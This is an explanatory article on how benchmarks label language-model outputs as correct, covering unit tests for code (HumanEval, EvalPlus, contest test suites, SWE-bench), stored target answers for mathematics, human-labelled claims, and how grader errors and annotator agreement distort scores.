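# How ground-truth labels for model correctness are made: unit tests for code, target answers for mathematics, and human-labelled claims for open text

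## What it means to label an output correct

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure an artificial intelligence system. For a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, the tasks may be programming exercises, mathematics problems or questions about the world. The result is usually a single figure, the share of correct outputs. Computing this figure requires deciding whether each output is correct. The verdict accepted as true is the ground-truth label, and the procedure that produces it is the grader. A grader can be a set of automatic tests, a comparison with a stored answer, a person, or another language model.

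A label is always a proxy for correctness. A program is correct if it does the right thing on every input it could receive, but nobody can run it on all of them. A mathematical solution is correct if every step holds, but a benchmark usually stores only the final number. A sentence about history is correct if things happened as described, but an annotator (a person who assigns labels) can only look for evidence. So benchmark builders choose something they can check and hope that it indicates whether the output is correct. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats all of them as proxies in this sense. Of these benchmarks, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching with a stored answer, 17.1% on an LLM judge (a language model prompted to decide whether an output is correct) and 13.0% on human ratings.

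Stand-ins for correctness go wrong in two ways. Some are poor proxies even when applied faithfully. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), which re-ran published methods for making models more truthful, calls the usual scores "mere proxies for factuality", partly because a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no support for it. Others are reasonable proxies but contain mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) pooled 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking benchmarks and found 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% too ambiguous to have a clear label. These are minimum figures, since people inspected only the 344 items that automatic screening had flagged. Correcting the wrong labels and dropping the ambiguous items moved one of the nine systems compared from second place to fifth.

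### Three kinds of evidence in one dataset

Most ground-truth labels come from running code against tests, comparing a final answer with a key, or having people judge the claims in a text. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023) used all three in *FACTOOL*, an early project, which makes the methods easy to compare. They built a tool for detecting factual errors in chatbot output, and to test it they needed outputs whose correctness they already knew. They collected responses from the ChatGPT of early 2023, so the error rates are out of date, but the same labelling problems remain.

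| Task | What decided the label | Outputs (correct / wrong) | Claims (true / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming exercises | Running the program against tests | 164 (109 / 55) | The program is the claim |
| Mathematics problems | Stored target value for the solution, the authors for each calculation | 100 (47 / 53) | 284 (246 / 38) |
| Knowledge questions | The authors | 50 (23 / 27) | 233 (177 / 56) |
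| Literature reviews | The authors | 100 (10 / 90) | 186 (33 / 153) |

The programming exercises came from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. Each comes with unit tests, automatic checks that run the program on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A program was labelled correct if it passed all its tests.

For mathematics, the team drew 100 problems from GSM-Hard and compared each solution with the target answer, the final value stored with the problem. GSM-Hard is a version of the school-level word problems in GSM8K with much larger numbers, so it needed new answers. *PAL* (2022), which introduced the dataset, used a language model to write a program for each of the 1,319 original problems. If the program gave the known answer, the authors put in the larger numbers, ran it again and stored the output as the new target answer. This worked on the first attempt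 for 71% of the problems, and repeated sampling handled nearly all the rest, leaving 50 for the authors to answer themselves. Most of the target answers therefore come from programs written by a language model, and the procedure assumes that a program is correct if it gives the known answer to the original problem. The authors checked 25 programs and found no exceptions, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

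The knowledge questions had neither tests nor an answer key, so the labels were given to claims, which are statements that can be judged true or false by themselves. A language model split the 50 answers into 233 short claims, and the authors labelled each one. *FIRE* (2024), a later fact-checking project, manually reviewed 45 of these claims that automatic checking had got wrong. It attributed none of the failures to a wrong label, but it judged seven claims to be unclear or subjective, eight to be debatable (the origin of fortune cookies, for one) and one not to be a claim at all. About a third of the 45 therefore had a label but no clear answer. The share in the whole set is probably much lower, because these were the claims most likely to have problems.

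### The label and the detector

The labels in the table are easy to confuse with the verdicts of FacTool, the tool under test, because FacTool also runs code and checks claims against evidence. FacTool is a detector that predicts whether an output is correct without seeing its label. The label is then used to score the prediction.

Labelling and detection look most similar in programming. The label comes from HumanEval's tests. The detector has no access to those tests, so it uses a language model to generate three test inputs and three new solutions to the same exercise. It runs every solution on every input and takes the most common result for each input as the expected one. The program being checked passes if it reproduces all of these results. This check can wrongly reject a program or wrongly accept one, and Chern and colleagues describe a case of each. In one exercise, all the generated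 solutions mishandled zero, so the most common result was wrong according to HumanEval's tests. In another, every generated input consisted of lower-case letters, so a program that mishandled capitals could have passed.

For knowledge questions, the detector searches the web and has a language model compare the claim with the snippets it finds. For mathematics, it turns each calculation into a line of Python and runs it. With GPT-4 as the underlying model, its verdicts matched the labels for 89% of the programs, 84% of the knowledge claims and 98% of the calculations.

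The distinction is easy to lose in practice. In its last experiment, the same paper used the detector to compare five chatbots on 60 prompts and treated it as a "golden evaluator". The detector's guesses served as the labels, so each of its mistakes counted for or against a chatbot without anyone being able to see it.

Automatic tests are supposed to produce labels that nobody can dispute, but inconsistent bookkeeping can still make those labels unclear. The dataset description lists 109 programs that passed their tests, whereas the precision and recall in the results are consistent only with 111. The difference of two programs in 164 hardly matters in size.

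### What exactly gets the label

In the mathematics set, 246 of the 284 calculations (87%) were true, but 53 of the 100 solutions were wrong. Both figures describe the same text, and a reader who saw only the first would think the model much better than a reader who saw only the second.

Arithmetic errors cannot account for the gap. There were only 38 false calculations, so even if each was in a different wrong solution, at least 15 of the 53 wrong solutions contained none. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper buys 5,364,765 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The model multiplied 5,364,765 by 5, which is a correct calculation but ignores the discount. A grader that checks only calculations cannot catch this mistake. The detector worked this way, and it passed 20 of the 53 wrong solutions (calculated from its published precision and recall).

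For the knowledge questions, the team labelled an answer correct only if every claim in it was true. Under that rule, 76% of claims were true but only 46% of answers were correct. If the false claims had been scattered at random, only about 28% of answers would have been correct, because answers averaged 4.7 claims and 0.76^4.7 is about 0.28. The false claims evidently clustered, so that some answers had several and many had none. Converting a per-claim score into a per-answer score therefore requires knowing how the errors cluster.

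The choice of unit can also change how models rank. In the comparison of five chatbots, the same grader judged the same set of responses both ways, and Claude-v1 scored higher than Bard on claims (64.0% against 61.2%, with the four tasks weighted) but lower on whole responses (26.7% against 33.3%). With 60 prompts, the second difference is only four responses, so it would be unwise to conclude anything about the two chatbots.

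Smaller units also have a drawback, because they give every error equal weight. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) split 170 answers to Japanese questions into 1,913 claims, about 11 per answer, and asked annotators how each claim related to the question. Only a quarter of the claims answered it directly. Suppose someone asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and the model replies that there is normally a fee, then correctly gives the number to dial and several other facts. The reply may score 90% by claims even though it answered the question wrongly. A single label for the whole answer would catch this error, but would penalise a minor error in an aside just as heavily. Neither unit is right in general, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one it counts.

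### False accepts, false rejects and the observed score

A grader can make two kinds of mistakes. A false accept is a wrong output marked correct, such as a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests. A false reject is a correct output marked wrong. For example, FacTool's detector rejected the calculation 60444034 / 12 = 5037002.83 because Python gave more digits, although the answer is correct to two decimal places.

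The effect of these mistakes on a benchmark score follows from simple counting. Let p be the model's true accuracy, r the share of correct outputs that the grader rejects, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Outputs marked correct come from two places: correct outputs that survive, which make up p(1 − r) of the total, and wrong outputs that get through, which make up (1 − p)f. The observed score q is their sum:

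q = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct outputs (r = 0.10) and accepts 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). If a model gets 800 of 1,000 tasks right, the grader rejects 80 of its correct outputs and accepts 10 of its 200 wrong ones, so the published score is 0.73. A better model with a true accuracy of 0.90 scores 0.815. Both scores are too low, and the gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 8.5. In general, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − r − f.

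Grading errors can raise a score as well as lower it. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that the observed score is too high when p is below f / (r + f) and too low when p is above it. This threshold is one third in the example just given. For a laxer grader with f = 0.30 and r = 0.10, it is 0.75, and a model that never produced a correct output would still score 0.30. A weaker model produces more incorrect outputs that the grader can accept by mistake and fewer correct ones that it can reject, so grading errors tend to raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones.

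If the labels are taken as the truth, FacTool's published results show that using the tool as a "golden evaluator" would have made one model look much worse at general knowledge than it was and much better at mathematics. On the 50 knowledge answers, FacTool rejected 9 of the 23 correct ones and accepted 2 of the 27 wrong ones, so the model would have scored 32% instead of 46%. On the mathematics problems, it rejected 2 of the 47 correct solutions and accepted 20 of the 53 wrong ones, so the model would have scored 65% instead of 47%.

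### Working back to the true score

Anyone who knows r and f can solve the equation for p:

p = (q − f) / (1 − r − f)

With the numbers above, (0.73 − 0.05) / 0.85 gives back 0.80. Epidemiologists know this method as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. To estimate r and f, a team counts the disagreements between the grader's verdicts and trusted labels on a sample of outputs.

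*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for the errors of a language model that judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model recognised 87.1% of the true matches and 96.8% of the non-matches. Correcting for these errors barely changes a raw match rate of 20%, but it lowers a raw rate of 6% to about 3.3%. When matches are rare, false accepts among the many non-matching pairs make up a larger share of the reported matches, just over half in the 6% case.

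The correction has fairly severe limits. It divides by 1 − r − f, so when the grader is little better than chance, the divisor is close to zero and small errors in r or f cause large errors in the result. It also cannot recover defects when the grader reports none. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of commercial agents that carry out transactions in conversation, describes a batch in which the LLM judge reported no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula returns zero or less for that batch, whatever the judge's error rates. The unit of labelling is again a problem in this study, which measured the judge's sensitivity per type of defect but its scores per conversational turn, so the corrected figures are good only to an order of magnitude.

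A more awkward assumption is that r and f are the same for every model. If they are, and 1 − r − f is positive, the grader can shrink the measured differences between models but cannot reverse their order, apart from sampling noise. If r or f varies between models, the order can be wrong. Suppose f is 0.05 for both of two models, and the grader rejects 5% of the correct outputs from a model with true accuracy 0.80 but 15% from a model with true accuracy 0.85, perhaps because the second model writes its answers in a format that the grader handles badly. Their measured accuracies are then 0.77 and 0.73, so the better model ranks lower.

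Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this happening with real models. The answer key put Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen 2.5 by 0.766 to 0.718 on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Fiedler then removed the final answer letter from each response and had a judge, Mistral Large, decide whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The judge's verdicts put Gemma 3 behind, 0.699 to 0.826. The judge had rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct responses and about 1% of Qwen 2.5's. Correcting both scores with error rates measured only on Qwen 2.5, which requires less labelling, widened Gemma 3's deficit to 33 points.

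A grader's error rate is always measured against some other label, so a false reject may not be the grader's mistake. For example, a model can pick the right letter on a multiple-choice question after bad reasoning. A judge that rejects the reasoning is then doing what its prompt asked, but the rejection is still counted as a false reject.

### Agreement between annotators

That other label usually comes from people. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that human evaluation is the truth and that humans either agree or have already resolved their disagreements. One way to test whether humans agree is to have two annotators label the same items independently and see how often their labels match.

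Raw percentage agreement makes annotators look more reliable than they are when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators label 100 claims. Each marks 90 true and 10 false, and they give the same label to 90 of the 100. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions, without reading the claims, would both say "true" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of claims and both say "false" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% of claims on average.

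Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement. With A for the observed agreement and E for the agreement expected from how often each annotator uses each label (the two ingredients as *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in AI-written papers, sets them out), the definition is:

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance. For the two annotators, it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If each had marked half the claims true, chance agreement would have been only 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa is therefore hard to interpret without the label frequencies.

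The low kappa in this example reflects real disagreement about which claims are false. The annotators agree that 85 claims are true and 5 are false, and they disagree on the other 10. Of the ten claims that one annotator calls false, the other calls only five false. If the labels are meant for scoring an error detector, those ten claims matter most, and their ground truth depends heavily on who labels them. Even a high kappa would not show that the labels are correct, because two annotators who rely on the same mistaken web page will agree with each other.

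## Unit tests written for coding problems

HumanEval, which supplied the programming labels in the FacTool dataset, set the pattern for many later coding benchmarks. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote its problems by hand to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They did not reuse existing exercises because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, a code-sharing site where more than ten public collections already contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

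Before HumanEval, researchers mostly graded a program by comparing its text with a reference solution, a program that the benchmark builder considers correct. This works badly because two programs can look very different and do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that incorrect programs often scored higher on text similarity than correct ones. They ran the programs against tests instead, which is also how programmers usually decide whether to accept new code.

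### From problem statement to label

A label based on running code comes about in six steps:

1. The model receives a problem statement. In HumanEval this is the opening of a Python function with a description of what the function should do, often with an example or two.
2. The benchmark builder chooses test inputs and leaves them out of the prompt. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average.
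3. Each input gets an expected output. People wrote HumanEval's tests by hand, but builders of larger test suites usually run the reference solution on each input and store the result.
4. The grader runs the model's program in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. Chen and colleagues also blocked nearly all network connections, since generated code is often faulty and could do damage.
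5. A program that takes too long fails. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, a benchmark of contest problems, allow one second per test.
6. The program counts as correct only if it passes every test. One that passes nine tests out of ten gets the same label as one that does not run at all.

SWE-bench and its successors, which take their tests from real software projects, also require a program to pass all the relevant tests.

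### A bug that three tests miss

In one HumanEval exercise, the task is to write a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, reproduce a wrong answer from ChatGPT that amounts to this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
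```

The line that computes `shared` is right. The return line then turns the sorted list into a set, which has no guaranteed order in Python, and back into a list.

| Input lists | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [] | [] | [] |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4] | [2, 3, 4] | [2, 3, 4] |
| [6, 8, 1] and [6, 8, 1] | [1, 6, 8] | [8, 1, 6] |

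The inputs in the top three rows come from HumanEval and look like a sensible selection: an empty list, a partial overlap and a larger overlap. Liu and colleagues added the input that exposes the bug. Standard Python starts a small set with eight slots and places each whole number according to its remainder after division by eight. The number 8 therefore goes in slot 0, ahead of 1 and 6. Numbers from 0 to 7 always come out in order, so any test that used only those numbers would pass.

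### How many tests it takes

Suppose a program gives the wrong result on a share e of all inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random, each independently of the others. The program survives all n tests with probability

(1 − e)^n

A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes all of 10 tests with probability 0.90 and all of 700 tests with probability below 0.001. A 95% chance of catching the bug takes about 300 tests. If the program is wrong on only one input in 10,000, a 95% chance takes about 30,000 tests, and a suite of 700 would miss the bug 93% of the time.

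Real suites do worse than this formula suggests because their inputs are not independent draws from everything the program might receive. Bugs tend to occur in special cases, such as an empty list, a tie or the largest permitted number, and a tester who overlooks a case usually leaves it out of every test. If there is a 30% chance that the tester never thought of empty lists, a program that fails only on empty lists has at least a 30% chance of passing, whether the suite has 10 tests or 700. Larger benchmarks still have this problem. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a contest program that passed its entire benchmark suite but failed on a newly generated input.

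Choosing test inputs deliberately, instead of drawing them independently at random, can also help the tester. One test with an empty list can catch a bug that hundreds of random tests miss if none of them includes an empty list, so most work on stronger test suites goes into choosing inputs.

### Generating harder inputs

Liu and colleagues added tests to HumanEval in a project called EvalPlus. They showed ChatGPT each reference solution and had it write about 30 difficult inputs per problem. A program then made small random changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, until it had about 1,000 more. For 83 of the problems, the team also wrote conditions that inputs must meet, so that the program could discard meaningless ones. The reference solution, corrected where necessary, supplied the expected outputs. The average number of tests per problem rose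 from 9.6 to 764.1. The starting figure is higher than Chen and colleagues' 7.7 because it counts the random checks in four problems as separate tests.

Scores fell for nearly all of the 26 models. The largest relative drop was 19.3% when models had one randomly sampled attempt per problem, and 28.9% when they had 100 attempts and needed only one success. With more attempts, it is more likely that at least one wrong program passes the tests. The counts below come from the published scores for one attempt per problem, without random sampling. The last column treats the larger suite's results as correct.

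| Model | Passed original tests | Passed larger suite | Wrong programs the original tests accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 20 of 39 (51%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 120 | 106 | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 16 of 60 (27%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 117 | 110 | 7 of 54 (13%) |
| StarCoder | 56 | 48 | 8 of 116 (7%) |

All of these models are long obsolete, but the last column matters for any benchmark. The false-accept rate varied by model and was by far the highest for the strongest one. A strong model's wrong programs may fail only on edge cases that a short suite does not test, while a weak model's tend to fail on almost any input. The differences were large enough to move Phind-CodeLlama from three problems behind ChatGPT to six ahead.

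Tests for contest problems must check speed as well as unusual values, because a logically correct program can still be far too slow. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines three generators. The first lists all small inputs, which covers most boundary cases. The second produces large random inputs and extreme values, including ones that overflow a number type or defeat a common shortcut. The third builds inputs on which an inefficient algorithm runs out of time. On 720 recent Codeforces problems, removing any one generator raised the false-accept rate only from 1.3% to between 1.4% and 1.7%, so the generators must catch many of the same incorrect programs.

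### Coverage, planted bugs and known wrong programs

Nobody can list all the bugs a test suite might miss, so researchers judge suites in other ways. The oldest is code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute. Coverage is easy to measure but rather weak. For example, the faulty `common` function has no branches, so a single test executes all of it, even if that test doesn't expose the fault.

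In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to the reference solution, such as replacing < with ≤, and counts how many of the resulting faulty programs fail a test. (EvalPlus uses "mutation" to mean changes to inputs.) A more direct check is to collect programs already known to be wrong and see whether they fail the tests.

Liu and colleagues compared these methods by cutting their large suite in three ways, each leaving between 11 and 14 tests per problem. GPT-4 scored 88.4% on the original tests and 76.2% on the full suite. It scored 86.0% on tests chosen to preserve branch coverage, which were hardly better than the original tests, and 82.9% on tests chosen to catch the same planted bugs as the full suite. Tests chosen to catch other models' wrong programs came closest to the full suite's score, at 78.7%, even though the selection used none of GPT-4's own mistakes.

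*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (Yang, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TestCase-Eval, a benchmark that measures how well language models write inputs that expose faulty programs. It has 500 Codeforces problems from 2024, each with 200 wrong submissions. In one task, the model sees only the problem and writes a set of inputs, and its score is the share of wrong submissions that at least one input exposes. In another task, the model sees one faulty program and must write an input that makes it fail.

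With 20 inputs per problem, Qwen3-32B exposed 95.7% of the wrong submissions, close to the 97.2% exposed by two experienced human contestants on a sample of 20 problems. On the targeted task, the same model scored 43.8% and the humans 93.3%. The model did much worse on programs that were too slow (21.2%) than on programs that gave a wrong answer (52.2%). It was the best of the 19 models on this task, though newer ones may do better.

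A score of 95.7% suggests that generated suites are nearly good enough. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, think that such figures are inflated, because most wrong submissions repeat a few common mistakes and a suite gets credit for every repetition. Their remedy is to record the results in a matrix with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test, where 1 means that the program fails the test. They give this example:

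| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so it adds no information. The other three columns are linearly independent, so the matrix has rank 3. In general, if the rank is r, some set of r columns is enough to compute all the others. A program with only zeros in those r columns would have zeros everywhere and would have passed the whole suite, but every program in the matrix failed at least one test. At most r of the existing tests are therefore needed to catch every program. Sometimes fewer are enough, as here, where tests 3 and 4 catch all four programs, though their results don't distinguish A's mistake from B's.

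The team applied this to contest data. For each problem, they kept as many wrong programs as the rank, chosen so that their failures overlap as little as possible. The resulting set has 9,347 programs for 877 problems, so the average rank is about 11. In principle, then, about 11 well-chosen tests per problem could match the full official suites on these mistakes. Generated suites fell far short of that, and the best combination of model and method caught just under 63% of the selected programs. On a sample of 100 problems, one method caught nearly all of the unfiltered wrong submissions but only a little over half of the selected ones. Using 20 random submissions per problem, an approach Luo and colleagues attribute to TestCase-Eval, inflated scores almost as much as using all of them.

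The rank gives a sufficient number of tests only for mistakes that someone has already made and the existing tests already catch. A new model may make mistakes that no contestant made.

### When the tests are wrong

A program must pass every test to count as correct, so adding tests can never raise a model's score. *OJBench* (2025) reports that every model scored lower on the benchmark's contest problems as the number of tests grew, and takes this as evidence that small test suites accept incorrect programs. That is probably right, but scores would also fall if some of the added tests rejected correct programs.

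Liu and colleagues reported that HumanEval's reference solutions were faulty for 18 of its 164 problems. Ten had wrong logic, five mishandled special cases and three were too slow. In a date-checking problem, a missing pair of brackets made the reference solution reject 31 December 1999. None of the original tests included such a date, so the fault did no harm until someone tried to use the solution to generate more tests.

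Contest datasets have a larger problem, because sites like Codeforces do not publish their full tests and dataset builders have to make their own. CodeContests, a collection of 13,610 problems, made them by randomly changing existing inputs. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write a validator for each problem, which checks whether an input meets the conditions in the problem statement. Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests passed. A typical invalid test contains a graph with a loop when the statement promises that there are none. Such an input has no correct output, and a correct program may well crash on it.

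Wang and colleagues also ran the suites on 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems. For over 4,000 of the problems, the CodeContests tests rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions, both because some test inputs were invalid and because many problems have several right answers while the dataset stored only one. The remedy for the second cause is a checker, a program that checks whether an output satisfies the problem's conditions instead of comparing it with a stored output.

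Zhou and colleagues compared their own test suites with four others, including those from TACO and HardTests, two more datasets with generated tests. They used 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct according to the contest sites.

| Test suite | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
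| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

All five suites rejected correct programs more often than they accepted wrong ones, although the usual worry about tests is that wrong programs pass. If the same rates held for model-written code, then by the formula for the observed score, a true difference of 10 points between two models would appear as 4.6 points on the CodeContests tests and 8.2 on AutoCode's.

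Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between accepting wrong programs and rejecting correct ones in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*. They had a model write input generators for CodeContests problems and took the expected outputs from human solutions, keeping a set of inputs only if at least two solutions agreed on every output. On 257 problems, the added tests cut the average share of wrong programs accepted from 8.27% to 2.11%, but they also cut the share of supposedly correct programs accepted from 99.99% to 89.98%. If all those programs really were correct, the enlarged suite would separate models slightly less well than the old one, because the gap between the two pass rates (1 − r − f) drops from 0.92 to 0.88.

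But some of them were not correct, as the team found when they examined individual problems. In one problem, the new tests rejected all 26 programs that had been wrongly accepted and only three that had been labelled correct, each of which had a real bug. In another, 88% of the programs labelled correct failed, mostly because the new inputs were too large to process in time. In a third, an input broke the problem's rules and 52% failed. A drop in the pass rate alone therefore does not show whether the test or the old label is wrong.

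Chambon and colleagues removed new tests on which more than 20% of the correct programs ran out of time. They also dropped any problem whose remaining tests still rejected more than a quarter of the correct programs or accepted more than 5% of the wrong ones. These and other filters reduced the set from 12,275 problems to 2,723. They point out that strict filtering favours easy problems, where the original tests were already adequate.

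Tests would be less reliable if a language model wrote the expected outputs as well as the inputs. In *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026), a model wrote both, and its expected output matched that of a trusted solution in only 75.6% of the checkable tests on one dataset and 70.8% on another.

### Proof instead of sampling

A proof can show that a program is correct for every permitted input. Someone first writes a formal specification in a logical language, with preconditions that state which inputs are allowed and postconditions that state how the output must relate to the input. A proof checker then confirms that the program meets the postconditions whenever the preconditions hold.

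Xie and colleagues did this for 1,006 contest problems, using programs in Rust and the Verus checker. A proof gives a much stronger guarantee than any test suite, but it guarantees only that the program meets the specification, which may fail to capture the problem. In one exercise, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The original specification did not rule out other negative positions, so it accepted the answer [−9, −8]. In another exercise, the specification allowed a program to return nothing even when a solution existed. A correct program also satisfies such a specification, so proving it correct does not reveal the flaw.

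To find these gaps, the team used tests that paired valid inputs with deliberately wrong outputs and checked whether the postconditions rejected them. The wrong outputs came either from planted bugs or from direct changes to the right answer. These tests exposed 60 incomplete postconditions, and human review found further faults, bringing the number of specifications that needed correction to 132 (13.1%). Most of these had already passed an expert review, so other faults may well remain.

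Proof is also available for fewer problems. Screening eliminated 2,294 of 3,654 candidates, mostly because they needed language features or data structures that the method could not handle, and the team could not complete another 354 within its time budget. In spring 2026, models were still much better at writing code than at proving it correct. GPT-5.5 wrote code that passed all the tests for 97.51% of the problems, but it produced an acceptable specification, program and proof together for only 6.76%. Given the specification and the code, it found a proof for 13.82% at the first attempt, and for 48.5% of a 200-problem sample when it could revise its proof up to ten times using the checker's error messages.

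### What correct behaviour leaves out

These tests and proofs check only what a program returns, so a program can pass and still have other faults, the most serious of which are security flaws. For example, a program that builds a database query by pasting in whatever a user types will find the right records for ordinary names, but a crafted "name" may give an attacker the whole database. Unless a test includes such an attack, the program gets the label "correct". The sandbox does not prevent this error, because it only protects the computer that runs the tests.

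Readability does not affect the label either. A program with meaningless variable names and three copies of the same loop passes the same tests as a tidy one, although it is harder for another programmer to change.

Unit tests penalise slow programs only if they are demanding enough to push those programs past the time limit. Chambon and colleagues report that correct human solutions took 0.088 seconds on average on the original CodeContests tests, which is too short to distinguish a good algorithm from a poor one. They cite a benchmark on which the model o4-mini solved 89.1% of the problems but scored only 56.9% when its programs were compared with human solutions on speed. Larger inputs make such differences visible, but the label then depends on the computer as well as the program. When the team reran unchanged programs on machines that were also training a model, the programs' speed ranking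 against human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average.

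## Tests taken from real software projects

HumanEval exercises and contest problems involve writing a short program from scratch, but most professional programming consists of changing large existing programs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measures this kind of work with tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django and the mathematics library SymPy. The codebase for an average task has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines.

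These projects keep public records on GitHub. Users report bugs and request features in posts called issues, and developers propose changes to the code in pull requests. The maintainers, who run the project, merge the pull requests they accept into the program. A merged pull request that resolves an issue often contains a fix and new tests for it. The issue can then serve as the task, the fix as the reference solution and the tests as the grader. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a patch, a set of edits to the project's files.

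### From a merged fix to a label

Jimenez and colleagues derived each task and its grader as follows:

1. They collected about 90,000 pull requests and kept the merged ones that resolve an issue and change the project's test files.
2. They separated the changes to the test files from the rest of the pull request. The rest is the reference solution, also known as the gold patch.
3. They added the new tests to the old code and ran them, then applied the gold patch and ran them again.
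4. Tests that failed the first time and passed the second became fail-to-pass tests, which check whether a patch resolves the issue. Tests that passed both times became pass-to-pass tests, which check that a patch has not broken something else. Tasks without a fail-to-pass test dropped out, as did those with installation or runtime errors.
5. To grade a model's patch, the benchmark software applies it to the old code and runs both groups of tests, all of which must pass.

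This left 2,294 tasks, of which the best model in 2023 solved about 2%. The procedure needs very little human work, but a label can rest on little evidence. The median task has 51 tests that check whether existing behaviour still works, but about 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so the evidence that the issue is resolved comes from a single test.

### Why a test for one fix misjudges others

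A HumanEval prompt names the function to write, so the tests can call every solution the same way. An issue often describes only a symptom, so whoever fixes it has to decide which function to change, what to call any new ones, and how to handle cases the issue doesn't mention. The developer who writes the tests already knows these decisions and only needs to confirm that one particular fix works. Another competent developer might decide differently and fail the tests.

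OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. One obvious fix is to make the setting work, but after some discussion in the pull request, the developers decided to retire it. Their test requires a warning that says so in exact wording, including two version numbers. The model has access to neither the discussion nor the test, so it has almost no chance of producing the required warning.

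Tests written for one fix can also be too weak. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a SymPy issue in which creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The gold patch corrected the faulty check. An AI tool's patch skipped the check when evaluation was off, which stopped the false error but also allowed points that do have imaginary coordinates. The patch passed because the benchmark's tests didn't cover that case.

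### Screening by people: SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well its models could work on their own, but suspected that unfair tasks made them look less capable than they were. In 2024, it had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded any task that at least one developer scored 2 or more on either question.

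On these criteria, 38.3% of the tasks had descriptions that were too vague and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. These and other faults eliminated 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540. OpenAI chose 500 of them, keeping as many of the hardest as it could, and published them as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set and 16% on the original benchmark. Scores rose even among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks had been unfair, though part of the overall rise could be because the remaining tasks were easier.

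Both rating scales were mainly about false rejects. Reviewers who thought a wrong patch could easily pass the tests could report this only in a free-text field. "Verified" therefore means that people looked hard for tests that were too strict, but much less systematically for tests that were too weak.

### The audit of 138 tasks

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. Of the 138 tasks, 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description.

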